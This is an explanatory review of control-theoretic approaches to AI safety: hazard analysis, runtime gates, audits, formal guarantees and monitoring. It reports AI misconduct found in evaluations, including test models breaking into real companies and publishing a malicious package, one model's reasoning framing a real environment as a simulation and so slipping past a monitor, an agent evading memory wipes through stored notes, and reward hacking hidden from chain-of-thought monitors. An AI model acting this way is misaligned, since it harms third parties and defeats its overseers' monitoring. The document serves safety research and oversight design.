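Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed this view in the early 2000s in an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP explains an accident as a loss of control rather than a chain of broken parts, as older models do. Either the system lacked a limit that would have kept it safe or nobody enforced that limit, so an accident can happen even when every part works. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs shook as they unfolded, the software interpreted the resulting sensor signal as a touchdown, and the engines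 shut off about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both did what their designers had specified. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the same warning about AI, that a loss can occur even when every component of a control loop operates properly.

Leveson arranges the controllers in a hierarchy. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains, and a higher controller may control it in turn. For the refund shop, the hierarchy runs from the legislature through the regulators, the shop's managers, the team that runs the agent, the gate and the agent, down to the customers' accounts. Commands pass down it when the legislature passes a law, the regulator turns the law into specific duties, the managers write a refund policy, the team sets the $500 threshold, and the gate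 allows or blocks each payment. Information also returns to the higher levels. The gate reads the order record, the team reads the gate's log, the managers read error rates and audit findings, and the regulator receives incident reports. An audit works mostly as a sensor, because the auditor reports a fault and a manager or regulator has to correct it.

Every controller also relies on a picture of what it controls, which Leveson calls its process model, and many accidents begin when that picture is wrong. If the team has given the agent a new tool for issuing store credit, but the managers still believe that the gate checks everything the agent pays out, they will see no reason to act. Late corrections can also make a control loop unstable, so a legislature that takes years to act can't correct individual bad refunds. The slower levels instead set limits for the faster ones.

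### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson built a hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), on this model. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure and ask how each command in it could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists the four ways: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when doing so causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.

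A coding agent's permission system has two main commands, blocking an action and granting access, and each can go wrong in all four ways.

| Kind of unsafe command | Blocking an action | Granting access |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent deletes a live database | The agent can't restore a backup after a crash |
| Given, and causes harm | The block stops a database update halfway and leaves the records inconsistent | The agent gets the live database when a test copy would do |
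| Wrong time or order | The block arrives after the deletion | Access begins before the backup has finished |
| Wrong duration | The block ends when the agent starts a new session | Access for a ten-minute job lasts all week |

In the last stage, analysts look for causes. The agent's access to the database might last all week because nobody is responsible for withdrawing permissions, because the engineer who granted it has moved to another team, or because the system doesn't list which permissions are still open. An automatic expiry time would deal with all three. A checklist that asked only whether the agent needed the database would not have revealed the problem, because the agent did need it.

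### What the method has found

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code. One safeguard wipes the agent's memory between tasks. Mylius found that the agent could get round this by storing notes for itself in the company's files and reading them after the wipe. The safeguard would probably have passed a checklist item on whether the software resets the memory.

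A broader study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), examined a coding agent and the people around it in a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. It used STPA and two related methods. One of these, STECA, is used to find missing controllers and feedback in a written plan, and it produced about 50 findings. The documents described sandboxes and monitors in some detail but often left out who was in charge. They named no owner for four duties: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the agent. They named someone who could expand a deployment before an audit but nobody who could reduce one.

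The documents had the same gap for the automated safeguards. For instance, they described a list of permitted commands without naming who writes it. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so many small exceptions could weaken the safeguard without anyone noticing. The researchers also questioned whether a monitor that reports after 30 minutes is fast enough for an agent that can make many changes in that time.

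These problems lie in the organisation, so tests of the model alone could not have found them. But a company may have made someone responsible for a duty without publishing the name, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts might draw the control structure differently. They compared their results with published safety frameworks and model evaluations. Neither their study nor Mylius's compared STPA with a checklist on the same system, so neither proves that STPA finds more than a good checklist would.

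The best evidence that STPA is worth the effort in practice comes from outside AI. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, but the pilot took little engineering time.

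### The Social Responsibility Stack

Engineers use STPA to find gaps in a control structure, but must fill them themselves. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes a complete structure with six layers. The first turns a value such as fairness into measurements and limits. The second predicts how the system will change the behaviour of the people and institutions around it. The third builds the limits into the model and its software. The fourth tracks how people use the system, such as whether doctors accept its advice without reviewing it. The fifth measures drift after deployment, and the sixth gives a governance board the authority to change the limits or suspend the system.

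Consider a hospital system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Two of the measurements in the fifth layer are

D = the distance between the model's current predictions for a group and its predictions at launch
A = 1 − (decisions without meaningful human review) / (all decisions)

In Basir's sample scorecard, D may not rise above 0.05 and A may not fall below 0.80. If 300 of 1,000 decisions received no meaningful review, A would be 0.70, which is below the limit. Software can respond at once by sending more uncertain cases to doctors. The board can then authorise a rollback to an earlier model or order retraining with more data on the affected patients. The response should be the smallest one that brings the system back within its limits, much as a safety filter picks the nearest safe action. Unlike a true barrier function, the framework responds only after the system has crossed a limit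 and doesn't guarantee that the system will stay within its limits.

Choosing the limits is harder than the scorecard suggests. It measures D by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, with logarithms to base 2, is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that never overlap. Suppose the model rated 20% of a certain group of patients as urgent at launch, but rates only 5% of similar patients as urgent a year later. D is about 0.04, too low to trigger an alarm, even though three-quarters of the urgent ratings have disappeared. A model that was unfair at launch and stayed equally unfair would show no drift, so the framework needs its separate limit on the difference between groups' rates of missed cases to detect the unfairness.

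Basir has not yet implemented the stack or tested it in an organisation. The examples from hospitals, vehicles and public benefits are illustrations.

### The CASE framework

*The CASE Framework* is aimed at companies that run many agents. It assigns a different discipline to each scale: control theory to the single agent, complexity theory to groups of agents, cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and organisations) to the people who supervise them, and reliability engineering to the whole fleet. Its most useful idea is a condition that human oversight has to meet:

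V(people) × G ≥ V(agents)

V(agents) is the variety of behaviour the agents can produce, V(people) is the variety their supervisors can deal with, and G is the factor by which tools such as automatic sorting multiply the supervisors' capacity. The number of cases can serve as a rough proxy for variety. If the agents produce 30,000 cases a day that need judgement and the staff can handle 600, the tools have to multiply that capacity by 50. Otherwise the company's human oversight is only nominal. Making agents easier to deploy makes the shortfall worse, because each new agent may interact with all the others. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950.

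The framework also ties an agent's freedom to its record. If the refund shop requires 99.5% of 50,000 yearly refunds to be correct, the agent has an error budget of 250 bad refunds. As the agent uses up this budget, the shop sends more of the agent's refunds to staff. Any shop with reliable error counts could run this feedback loop.

The supporting evidence comes from public records. Of 62 documented failures of AI agents, 82% involved more than one of the four scales. None of 22 commercial and open-source tools fully covered interactions between agents, and none of 35 company deployments showed evidence of any safeguard at that level. These figures depend on what companies choose to publish. Language models did the initial coding of the failures, and two models from different companies agreed only moderately.

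CASE is based more on practice than the Social Responsibility Stack, since its developers drew on agent platforms they had run at very large companies. But they report no comparison of failures before and after a company adopted it, and they say the proper test would be independent trials in several organisations.

### Which rules software can enforce

A control structure works only if each rule sits at a level that can enforce it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a rubric of six criteria for deciding which rules software should enforce while an agent runs. In its case study of a purchasing agent, a rule that orders above €5,000 need human approval rates "high", a rule that every action must be traceable to someone and replayable rates "medium to high", and a rule that the agent should rank suppliers fairly rates "low".

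| Criterion | Spending limit | Fairness across groups | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm must be stopped in advance | Yes, before the money leaves | Rarely, since unfairness shows up over many decisions | Partly, since nobody can recreate a missing record |
| Software can see the facts in time | Yes: the amount and the approval | Often not: the shop may not know which group a customer belongs to | Who did what, yes; why, often not |
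| The rule is precise | Yes | No: definitions of fairness can conflict | Yes for keeping records |
| Little judgement needed | Yes | No | Little to record an action, a lot to assign blame |
| Mistakes are hard to undo | Often | Sometimes | Yes, if records are lost |
| The evidence is clear | Yes | Statistical and open to dispute | Yes, if the logs are complete |

The shop should therefore put the spending limit in its gate. For accountability, the gate can block any action that lacks a record and a responsible person, but somebody has to examine the records later. Fairness belongs mainly in design, audits and human review. This is compatible with the numerical limit on unfairness in the Social Responsibility Stack, because the limit applies to many decisions over a period and leads to a slower correction rather than blocking a single unfair refund.

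Koch also requires every rule to have a named owner and to leave evidence of its use, which would close several of the gaps in the public documents on coding agents. Nobody has yet tested this proposed method on real deployments.

### When test environments reached the real internet

Supporters of runtime control could argue that a sufficiently fast and complete gate would make audits and written policy unnecessary. The 2026 incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a good way to examine that claim, because the company has published what each safeguard did.

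Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built them.

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It stole credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
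- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

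A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had happened in January.

At the policy level, a contract or procedure should have made someone responsible for checking that the test network was sealed. Both companies believed it was, so they shared a wrong process model. Anthropic later admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. It now asks partners to verify the seal before every evaluation. It also asks them to put the instruction "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of the statement "You do not have internet access", which can turn out to be false.

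At the runtime level, a monitor should have ended the tests when the models reached the internet, but none was running. Anthropic had left out its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

Audits should have caught what the monitors missed, but Anthropic usually ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of its test transcripts. Its pre-release checks of the models' behaviour gave no warning either. None of those checks had combined signs that the network was real with a task that the model couldn't solve within the rules.

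PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package in less than an hour. Nothing else caught the models at the time, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The next day, it found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth only in August, seven months after it happened, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR.

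Anthropic then ran its existing monitors on the records of the first three incidents.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that auto mode would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Actions that the after-the-fact monitor flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Caught mainly because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

The after-the-fact monitor missed the worst incident because it read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. This supports the design of auto mode, which hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. Anthropic's new blocking monitor reliably catches all these behaviours, but the company built it after seeing the incidents, so its success is weak evidence about whether it would catch behaviours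 Anthropic hasn't anticipated.

Part of the problem began during training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when it couldn't complete a task legitimately. Employees found the other version more usable, and safety tests showed only a small difference, so the company released that one. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

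There is still a strong case for runtime control here. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test network had been isolated as intended, so one working barrier would have been enough. But the barrier failed because nobody had checked it, and the product safeguards were off because people had chosen to disable them. Runtime control can't correct either problem, so companies need written policy to settle which controls must run, and audits to find out whether they did. Policy and audits also need runtime control, because the package reached 15 systems within an hour, far too fast for an auditor or a regulator to stop it.

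The incidents also support using outside examiners. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after a longer study, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured their task and had acted recklessly. It has given METR access to staff and transcripts for an independent investigation.

### The complexity objection

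This view assumes that the higher levels of the hierarchy can steer the lower ones. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, rejects that assumption for AI regulation, arguing that companies, users, models and regulators form a complex adaptive system, in which each part responds to the others and to the rules. A new law is then another disturbance to which they all adapt. Companies may redesign a product to fall just outside a regulated category, move the work to another country or pass the risk on to their customers. Harm shifts to places that regulators watch less closely, even as the paperwork for the regulated product improves.

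The refund shop could have the same problem with its $500 limit. A customer who wants $900 back without waiting for approval may ask for two refunds of $450. The number of large unapproved refunds falls to zero, and the shop loses as much money as before. A manager who looked only at that number would think the rule had worked.

A control engineer can reply that feedback exists to deal with disturbances. Paz's remedy is itself a feedback loop, in which regulators introduce a rule, observe what happens and revise it, and Paz still writes of steering the system away from harmful patterns. The objection is therefore strongest against laws that fix their categories in advance and measure only compliance. It also identifies a difference between a society and a machine, because companies employ people to study regulations, whereas a hill does not respond to a car's cruise control. A correction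 that works in the first year may do little in the third, and a controller designed to expect a steady response could keep applying it without effect.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, start from much the same theory but take a more favourable view of regulation. They argue that a fault in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it, so regulators must be able to act early and on a large scale. They compare this with a pandemic, in which lockdowns do most good at the start, when officials know least. This advice is hard to combine with pure feedback, which corrects errors only after they occur. A regulator that follows the advice will sometimes restrict a system that would have done no harm.

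Kolt and colleagues also want rules that adapt as evidence arrives. They note that the main frameworks can be amended but don't specify what information should lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would need to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list or removing one. In control terms, the law can make corrections but has no agreed sensor. Kolt and colleagues think some of this vagueness is useful, because no list of triggers could cover every contingency.

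Paz presents no data on how often regulation displaces harm. Researchers could collect some when the EU's duties for lending and hiring software take effect. They would need to count harms from the regulated products and from similar products just outside the definition, starting well before that date. If harm from the regulated products fell and harm from the similar ones rose by as much, the law would have displaced the harm without reducing it.

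## Whether safety can be specified and measured precisely enough

Regulators can count harms only if they agree on what a harm is and can detect it. Runtime control depends even more on both conditions, because a gate or feedback loop needs a definition of harm that software can check and a sensor that detects the harm in time.

Many defenders of written policy and audit think the most important harms can be neither specified nor measured precisely enough. Nobody has a formula for manipulation, and Koch's rubric gives fairness a low rating for runtime enforcement. A model that deceives its users may leave nothing in the logs for a sensor to detect. Unlike a gate, an auditor or a judge can apply a vague standard to a particular case and give reasons.

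Supporters of control answer that engineers can specify far more than they do today, especially now that AI can help write specifications and proofs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the most ambitious version of this answer in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system will break the specification.

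Take an AI that balances an electricity grid. The world model contains equations for how the grid responds when a power station changes its output, together with the range of demand that customers might create. The specification could be

P(blackout this year, with the AI) ≤ P(blackout this year, if the AI does nothing) + 0.0001

so that nobody blames the AI for a blackout that would have happened anyway. The AI designs a controller and supplies a certificate, a mathematical object that makes the safety claim easy to check. A barrier function is one example. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but checking it takes much less work. A small, trusted program can therefore do the checking even if nobody trusts the AI that designed the controller.

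While the grid runs, a monitor compares its measurements with the world model. If they don't fit, a backup controller takes over. The engineers can certify the controller, monitor and backup as one system. This certification is a stronger claim than a learned barrier inside a language model can support, because the specification concerns blackouts rather than the language model's activations.

### What ARIA changed

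ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA planned to show AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

The plan changed within two years. ARIA had been about to fund a team to develop the machine-learning side of the programme, but it cancelled that part and moved its £18 million into mathematical tools. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said ARIA would probably have chosen no team, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities soon. Dalrymple became an adviser, and ARIA announced Nora Ammann as the new director on its *Safeguarded AI* page.

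In May 2026, Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Software is the easiest place to start because its world model can be nearly exact, since the rules of a programming language are written down, unlike those of a human body. A project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, has already put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. Attackers hired to test the software failed to break the verified parts. One of these was seL4, the core of an operating system, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code but took roughly 20 person-years to verify. Ammann expects AI to greatly reduce that effort.

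The programme runs until the end of 2027. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all of it for applications. Ammann's account gives aims rather than results, so it offers no evidence yet that a guarantee can cover an AI system acting in the physical world. ARIA dropped the machine-learning work because AI was improving faster than expected, not because the idea had failed. However, the move towards software suggests that the harder cases remain some way off.

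### How complete a world model must be

In the August 2024 critique *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols and protects people only if the symbols match the world. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules to put into a world model. Even with such rules, the software would need accurate data about the starting conditions. To prove that a DNA-synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, for example, engineers would need to model what each molecule does inside a human body. Dickson also pointed out that to confirm a proof about a physical machine, somebody has to inspect the machine and see whether it matches the description.

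Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this. Their model of the world needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and where its builders are unsure, it should overestimate what could go wrong. The grid's engineers can assume that demand may fall anywhere within a wide range and prove that the controller copes with all of it, without predicting when each household will boil a kettle. But a wider range leaves fewer actions that can be proved safe, so the controller has to be more cautious.

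This answer works well when engineers can put limits on what might happen. They can do this for electricity demand, but nobody knows how to do it for the ways a chatbot might influence a lonely user. For the DNA machine, engineers could replace "harmful" with "similar to a known pathogen", which software can check. But their proof would then cover only pathogens similar to those on a list, which might leave out a new one.

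Ammann partly concedes Dickson's point about inspection. She lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in front of them and not a different one. An audit could help establish that.

### Where the 24.8% to 34.2% comes from

Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to write the specification, and most safety rules begin as ordinary sentences. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and called specification the bottleneck. Their main evidence is that language models kept the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into a planning language. Most of their principal findings rest on one or two studies each, and they give these findings the lowest grade of certainty.

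Both percentages come from one experiment on models from 2024. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, tested translation into PDDL, a language for describing tasks so that a conventional program called a planner can solve them. In PDDL a state is a set of true facts, and each action has conditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

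The tasks were simple puzzles about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The researchers used handwritten templates to generate 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct translations, and kept about 16,000 for testing. Some descriptions listed every fact, such as "b2 is on b3". Others only summarised the scene, such as by saying that all the blocks should be in one tower. Given a description and the list of possible actions, the model had to write the starting facts and the goal.

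Marking the answers was difficult because many different files can describe the same puzzle. The researchers' software converts each file into a network of objects and facts, adds any unstated facts that the goal implies, and then checks whether the objects can be paired so that the two networks are identical.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% of its files described a puzzle that could be solved, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. In about 70% of cases, a planner could produce a valid plan for the wrong task. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, after the researchers had trained it on their own examples.

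Many of the errors came from the models sorting objects into types, rather than from misunderstanding a sentence. Types are common in PDDL, but the block and ball puzzles did not use them. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

The figures are also out of date. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 of the same puzzles. Each model could revise its translation up to twice, using error reports from a planner, other software and a second language model acting as a critic.

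| Model | Meaning kept, no worked example | Meaning kept, one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

So the claim that language models usually lose the meaning no longer holds for these puzzles, although 60 correct answers with no errors are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, by the rule of three.

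The results are harder to interpret for tasks that involve time and quantities. The automatic checks accepted at least 93% of the two stronger models' translations, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference answer. A mismatch doesn't prove an error, because two different files can express the same task. Rosa and colleagues had no test of meaning for these tasks, so we don't know how many of the accepted translations were right.

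Writing a safety rule is also harder than the task in either test, because the test descriptions were already close to PDDL and the researchers supplied the vocabulary. A shop that wants its agent to "treat customers fairly" has to decide which facts matter before anyone can translate that sentence.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose the refund shop's policy is never to refund more than the customer paid. An engineer codes the rule as "each refund must be no larger than the price of the order", and a verifier proves that the agent can never break it. A customer who paid $80 then asks for an $80 refund twice and receives $160. The proof is correct, but it covers a different rule from the one the shop wanted. The shop may even be worse off than it would be without the proof, if managers rely on it and stop checking refunds by hand.

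Dantas and colleagues call this the false-assurance problem. A simple inequality shows how much it matters:

chance of harm ≤ chance that the specification is wrong + chance that the world model is wrong + chance that the system breaks a correct specification in a correct model

A proof reduces only the last term. If that term is one in a million and the specification has a 2% chance of being wrong, the lowest limit the shop can claim is about 2%. Reducing the term to one in a billion would make no practical difference. The risk of a wrong specification also grows with the number of rules. At GPT-5.5's better error rate of 1.7%, 20 independently translated rules would have a 29% chance of including at least one error.

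Only people can tell whether a formal rule matches what they meant. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit them carefully. ARIA wants tools that help by looking for edge cases. For the shop, such a tool might search for the strangest payments the coded rule permits and show the manager two $80 refunds on an $80 order. The manager would see the error without reading any logic. If reviewers caught two in three wrong translations, the 29% would fall to about 11%.

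The evidence so far suggests that a second language model is a poor substitute. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13.

| | Critic accepted it | Critic rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation kept the meaning | 9 | 8 |
| Translation lost the meaning | 3 | 4 |

The critic in the main experiments was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, so a stronger critic might do much better. The sample is also tiny. The audit treats human judgement as correct, so it can't show how many errors people miss. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which is a reason for caution. But a specification may get more attention than a command, because a reviewer reads it once instead of approving hundreds of requests in a day.

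Reviewers may also disagree about what the rule should be. An extra blackout risk of 0.0001 a year might be acceptable to someone who wants cheap electricity but alarming to someone on a ventilator at home. Ammann accepts that specifications involve such choices, and ARIA sought proposals from economists, lawyers and political scientists on how the public could help make them. Even the strongest programme for mathematical control therefore depends on decisions that are normally recorded in written policy.

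### When correction spoils the sensor

A sensor may stop working once developers use its readings to correct the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google, when a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) reached the model's written reasoning during one training run.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that usually accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured only the words about hacking would have concluded that the penalty was working.

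If there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, and the number of hacks grew in line with those features, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled. For a monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned but no others, the false negative rate would have more than tripled.

This did not require a plan to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores better. The model could avoid the penalty by hacking less or by writing less about hacking, and writing less about it let the model keep all the reward it earned from hacking.

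In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. But both were single runs, and the one with the penalty was small and not part of any product.

OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in March 2025, in *CoT Monitoring*. Agents trained with direct pressure on their reasoning quickly learned to hide their intent and kept misbehaving. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi concluded that developers should never train models this way. Less direct pressure may matter too. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to hack. The model's reasoning failed to match its actions only in the run that included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is weak evidence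 because it again compares only two runs.

Critics of feedback during self-improvement worried about a model that hides a fixed amount of misbehaviour from its sensor. In Google's run, the correction itself increased the hidden amount, so stronger feedback could have improved the sensor's readings while making the model's behaviour worse.

Developers can protect the sensor by reading a model's reasoning without training on it, and Google cites the run as a reason for following that rule. This written policy keeps a control mechanism usable. Because the penalty was accidental, a company also needs someone to check its training setup. Even then the protection is incomplete, because if staff use the reasoning to find hacks and then train the model against them, a model that never mentions its hacks will escape correction more often.

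### Results that would settle it

Researchers could test specifications on real policies instead of puzzles. They might take 100 rules from companies' handbooks, have AI systems and engineers turn them into code, and compare the code's verdicts on thousands of invented cases with those of the people who wrote the rules. If they also planted known errors in some of the coded rules, they could measure how many of those errors human reviewers find. If very few disagreements remained after review, that would answer much of the translation objection for rules of that kind.

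Another experiment would test how many harms a team can specify in advance. Before a new AI product's release, the team would write checkable rules for it and list the data that sensors would record. A year later, independent investigators would count how many of the product's incidents broke one of those rules and showed up in the data early enough to stop. The rules must be fixed beforehand because almost any harm looks easy to define afterwards. A high share would support the control-theoretic approach. If most incidents were of kinds the team hadn't listed, the result would support audits and giving people broad authority to intervene.

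Researchers should test sensors by deliberately repeating Google's accident as an experiment, with many runs, penalties of different strengths and a second measure of hacking that never influences training. They could include sensors that read activations. If a sensor stayed accurate when used in training, developers could use its feedback where they now have to avoid doing so.

The guarantees can be tested directly. Suppose ARIA's teams certified that a grid controller would fail on no more than one day in 1,000, and it failed on five of its first 1,000 days. If the guarantee were correct, the chance of a result that bad would be about 0.4%. The specification would be fine, but the world model would almost certainly be wrong. Nobody can yet run the same test for manipulation, because people have not agreed on which conversations count as failures.

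## Whether blocking unsafe actions makes the outcome safe

Suppose the refund shop has the right rule, and its gate blocks every refund to an unverified customer. This stops bad payments, but the shop may still owe a blocked customer money. The agent can check the customer's identity and try again, give up, or look for another way to pay. Critics of enforcement think agents too often give up or find another unsafe route, so blocking has serious drawbacks and leaves few tasks finished safely. Supporters think a blocked agent mostly needs to know what to do instead.

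### The verifier tax

The critics' main evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks with simulated customers from τ-bench. Each model ran every task three times in each of three arrangements, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

- In the baseline, the model proposed a tool call and the software carried it out at once.
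- In Triad, the same model played three roles. A planner chose the next step, an actor wrote the call, and a verifier approved or rejected it.
- Triad-Safety worked the same way, but the verifier's instructions also included the airline's or shop's rules.

After a rejection, the actor received the reason and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

An episode counted as a success if the database ended up in the correct state. The success was safe if the agent also followed the rules on verifying identity, getting the customer's consent and using real identifiers, and unsafe if it reached the correct state by breaking one of them. In one baseline episode, a customer refused to give any personal details. The agent searched for a "John Doe" with the zip code 12345 and got into an account in the test database, and the episode counted as a success.

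The table gives the share of episodes that succeeded, followed by the share that succeeded safely. All other episodes failed.

| Model and tasks | Baseline | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 0.0% | 25.3%, 0.7% | 23.3%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 0.0% | 20.0%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 0.7% | 26.0%, 5.3% | 25.3%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 2.6% | 5.5%, 4.4% | 5.5%, 2.9% |

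Sah and colleagues report that the verifier caught up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Setups with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline, an overhead they call the verifier tax.

The 94% comes from GPT-OSS-20B's retail tasks. The paper describes it in some places as a share of episodes and in others as a share of proposed actions. It can't be a share of all episodes, because the paper lists 188 interventions in 345 Triad episodes and 157 in 345 Triad-Safety episodes, so at most about half of the episodes contained one.

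### What the experiment did not test

Safe success was between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier and between 0% and 5.3% with one, so the results do not show that blocking made it rarer. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, it rose from one episode in 150 to eight with Triad and seven with Triad-Safety. Overall success barely changed. Both models were poor at the tasks, failing more than 70% of episodes in every setting.

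The verifier also had a large gap. Its instructions were to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity, so it would probably have approved a call like the John Doe search. Invented identifiers were the most common violation, appearing in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. Sah and colleagues propose closing the gap with a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier record. For a name and zip code, the code would have to search the customer's own messages.

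This was not strict enforcement either. The same small model wrote and judged each action, so the verifier could make the same mistakes as the actor. After three rejections, the software accepted the last proposal anyway, but this made almost no difference to the results. It happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and when the researchers recounted all 28 as failures, the number of successes fell by one.

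Sah and colleagues put more weight on what happened after a rejection. They report that GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in about 21% of airline episodes with an intervention, and that recovery was close to zero in the harder retail cases. However, the models seldom succeeded even without a rejection or tool error. Across both verifier arrangements, 21.3% of such episodes succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with only a rejection and 7.7% of those with both. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections and tool errors, so the verifier may not have caused even the small gap between episodes with only a rejection and those with neither.

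Part of the token use came from the planner, which a gate does not need. A rule checker such as AgentSpec uses no tokens to check an action, although the agent still uses some when it tries again after a block.

### Instructions that the agent may ignore

*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) argues that an agent can behave well on average and still fail to stop when someone with authority tells it to. The paper's benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 risky tasks split evenly among six categories, including gaining lasting access to a computer, tampering with trusted software and gathering information about internal systems.

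The researchers tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with GPT-5.2 as its model. The agent could edit files, run commands and use the web inside an isolated container that held fake passwords. Another AI model read the record of each session and judged whether the agent had made real progress towards something it was not allowed to do. The failure-to-yield rate is the share of sessions in which the judge found such progress.

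That rate was 0.63 with no added safeguards. It was 0.58 with SafeSkills, a set of publicly available safety skills, and 0.59 with AutoSkills, which selects skills for each task and writes new ones after failures. For gathering internal information, the three rates were 0.93, 0.90 and 0.91.

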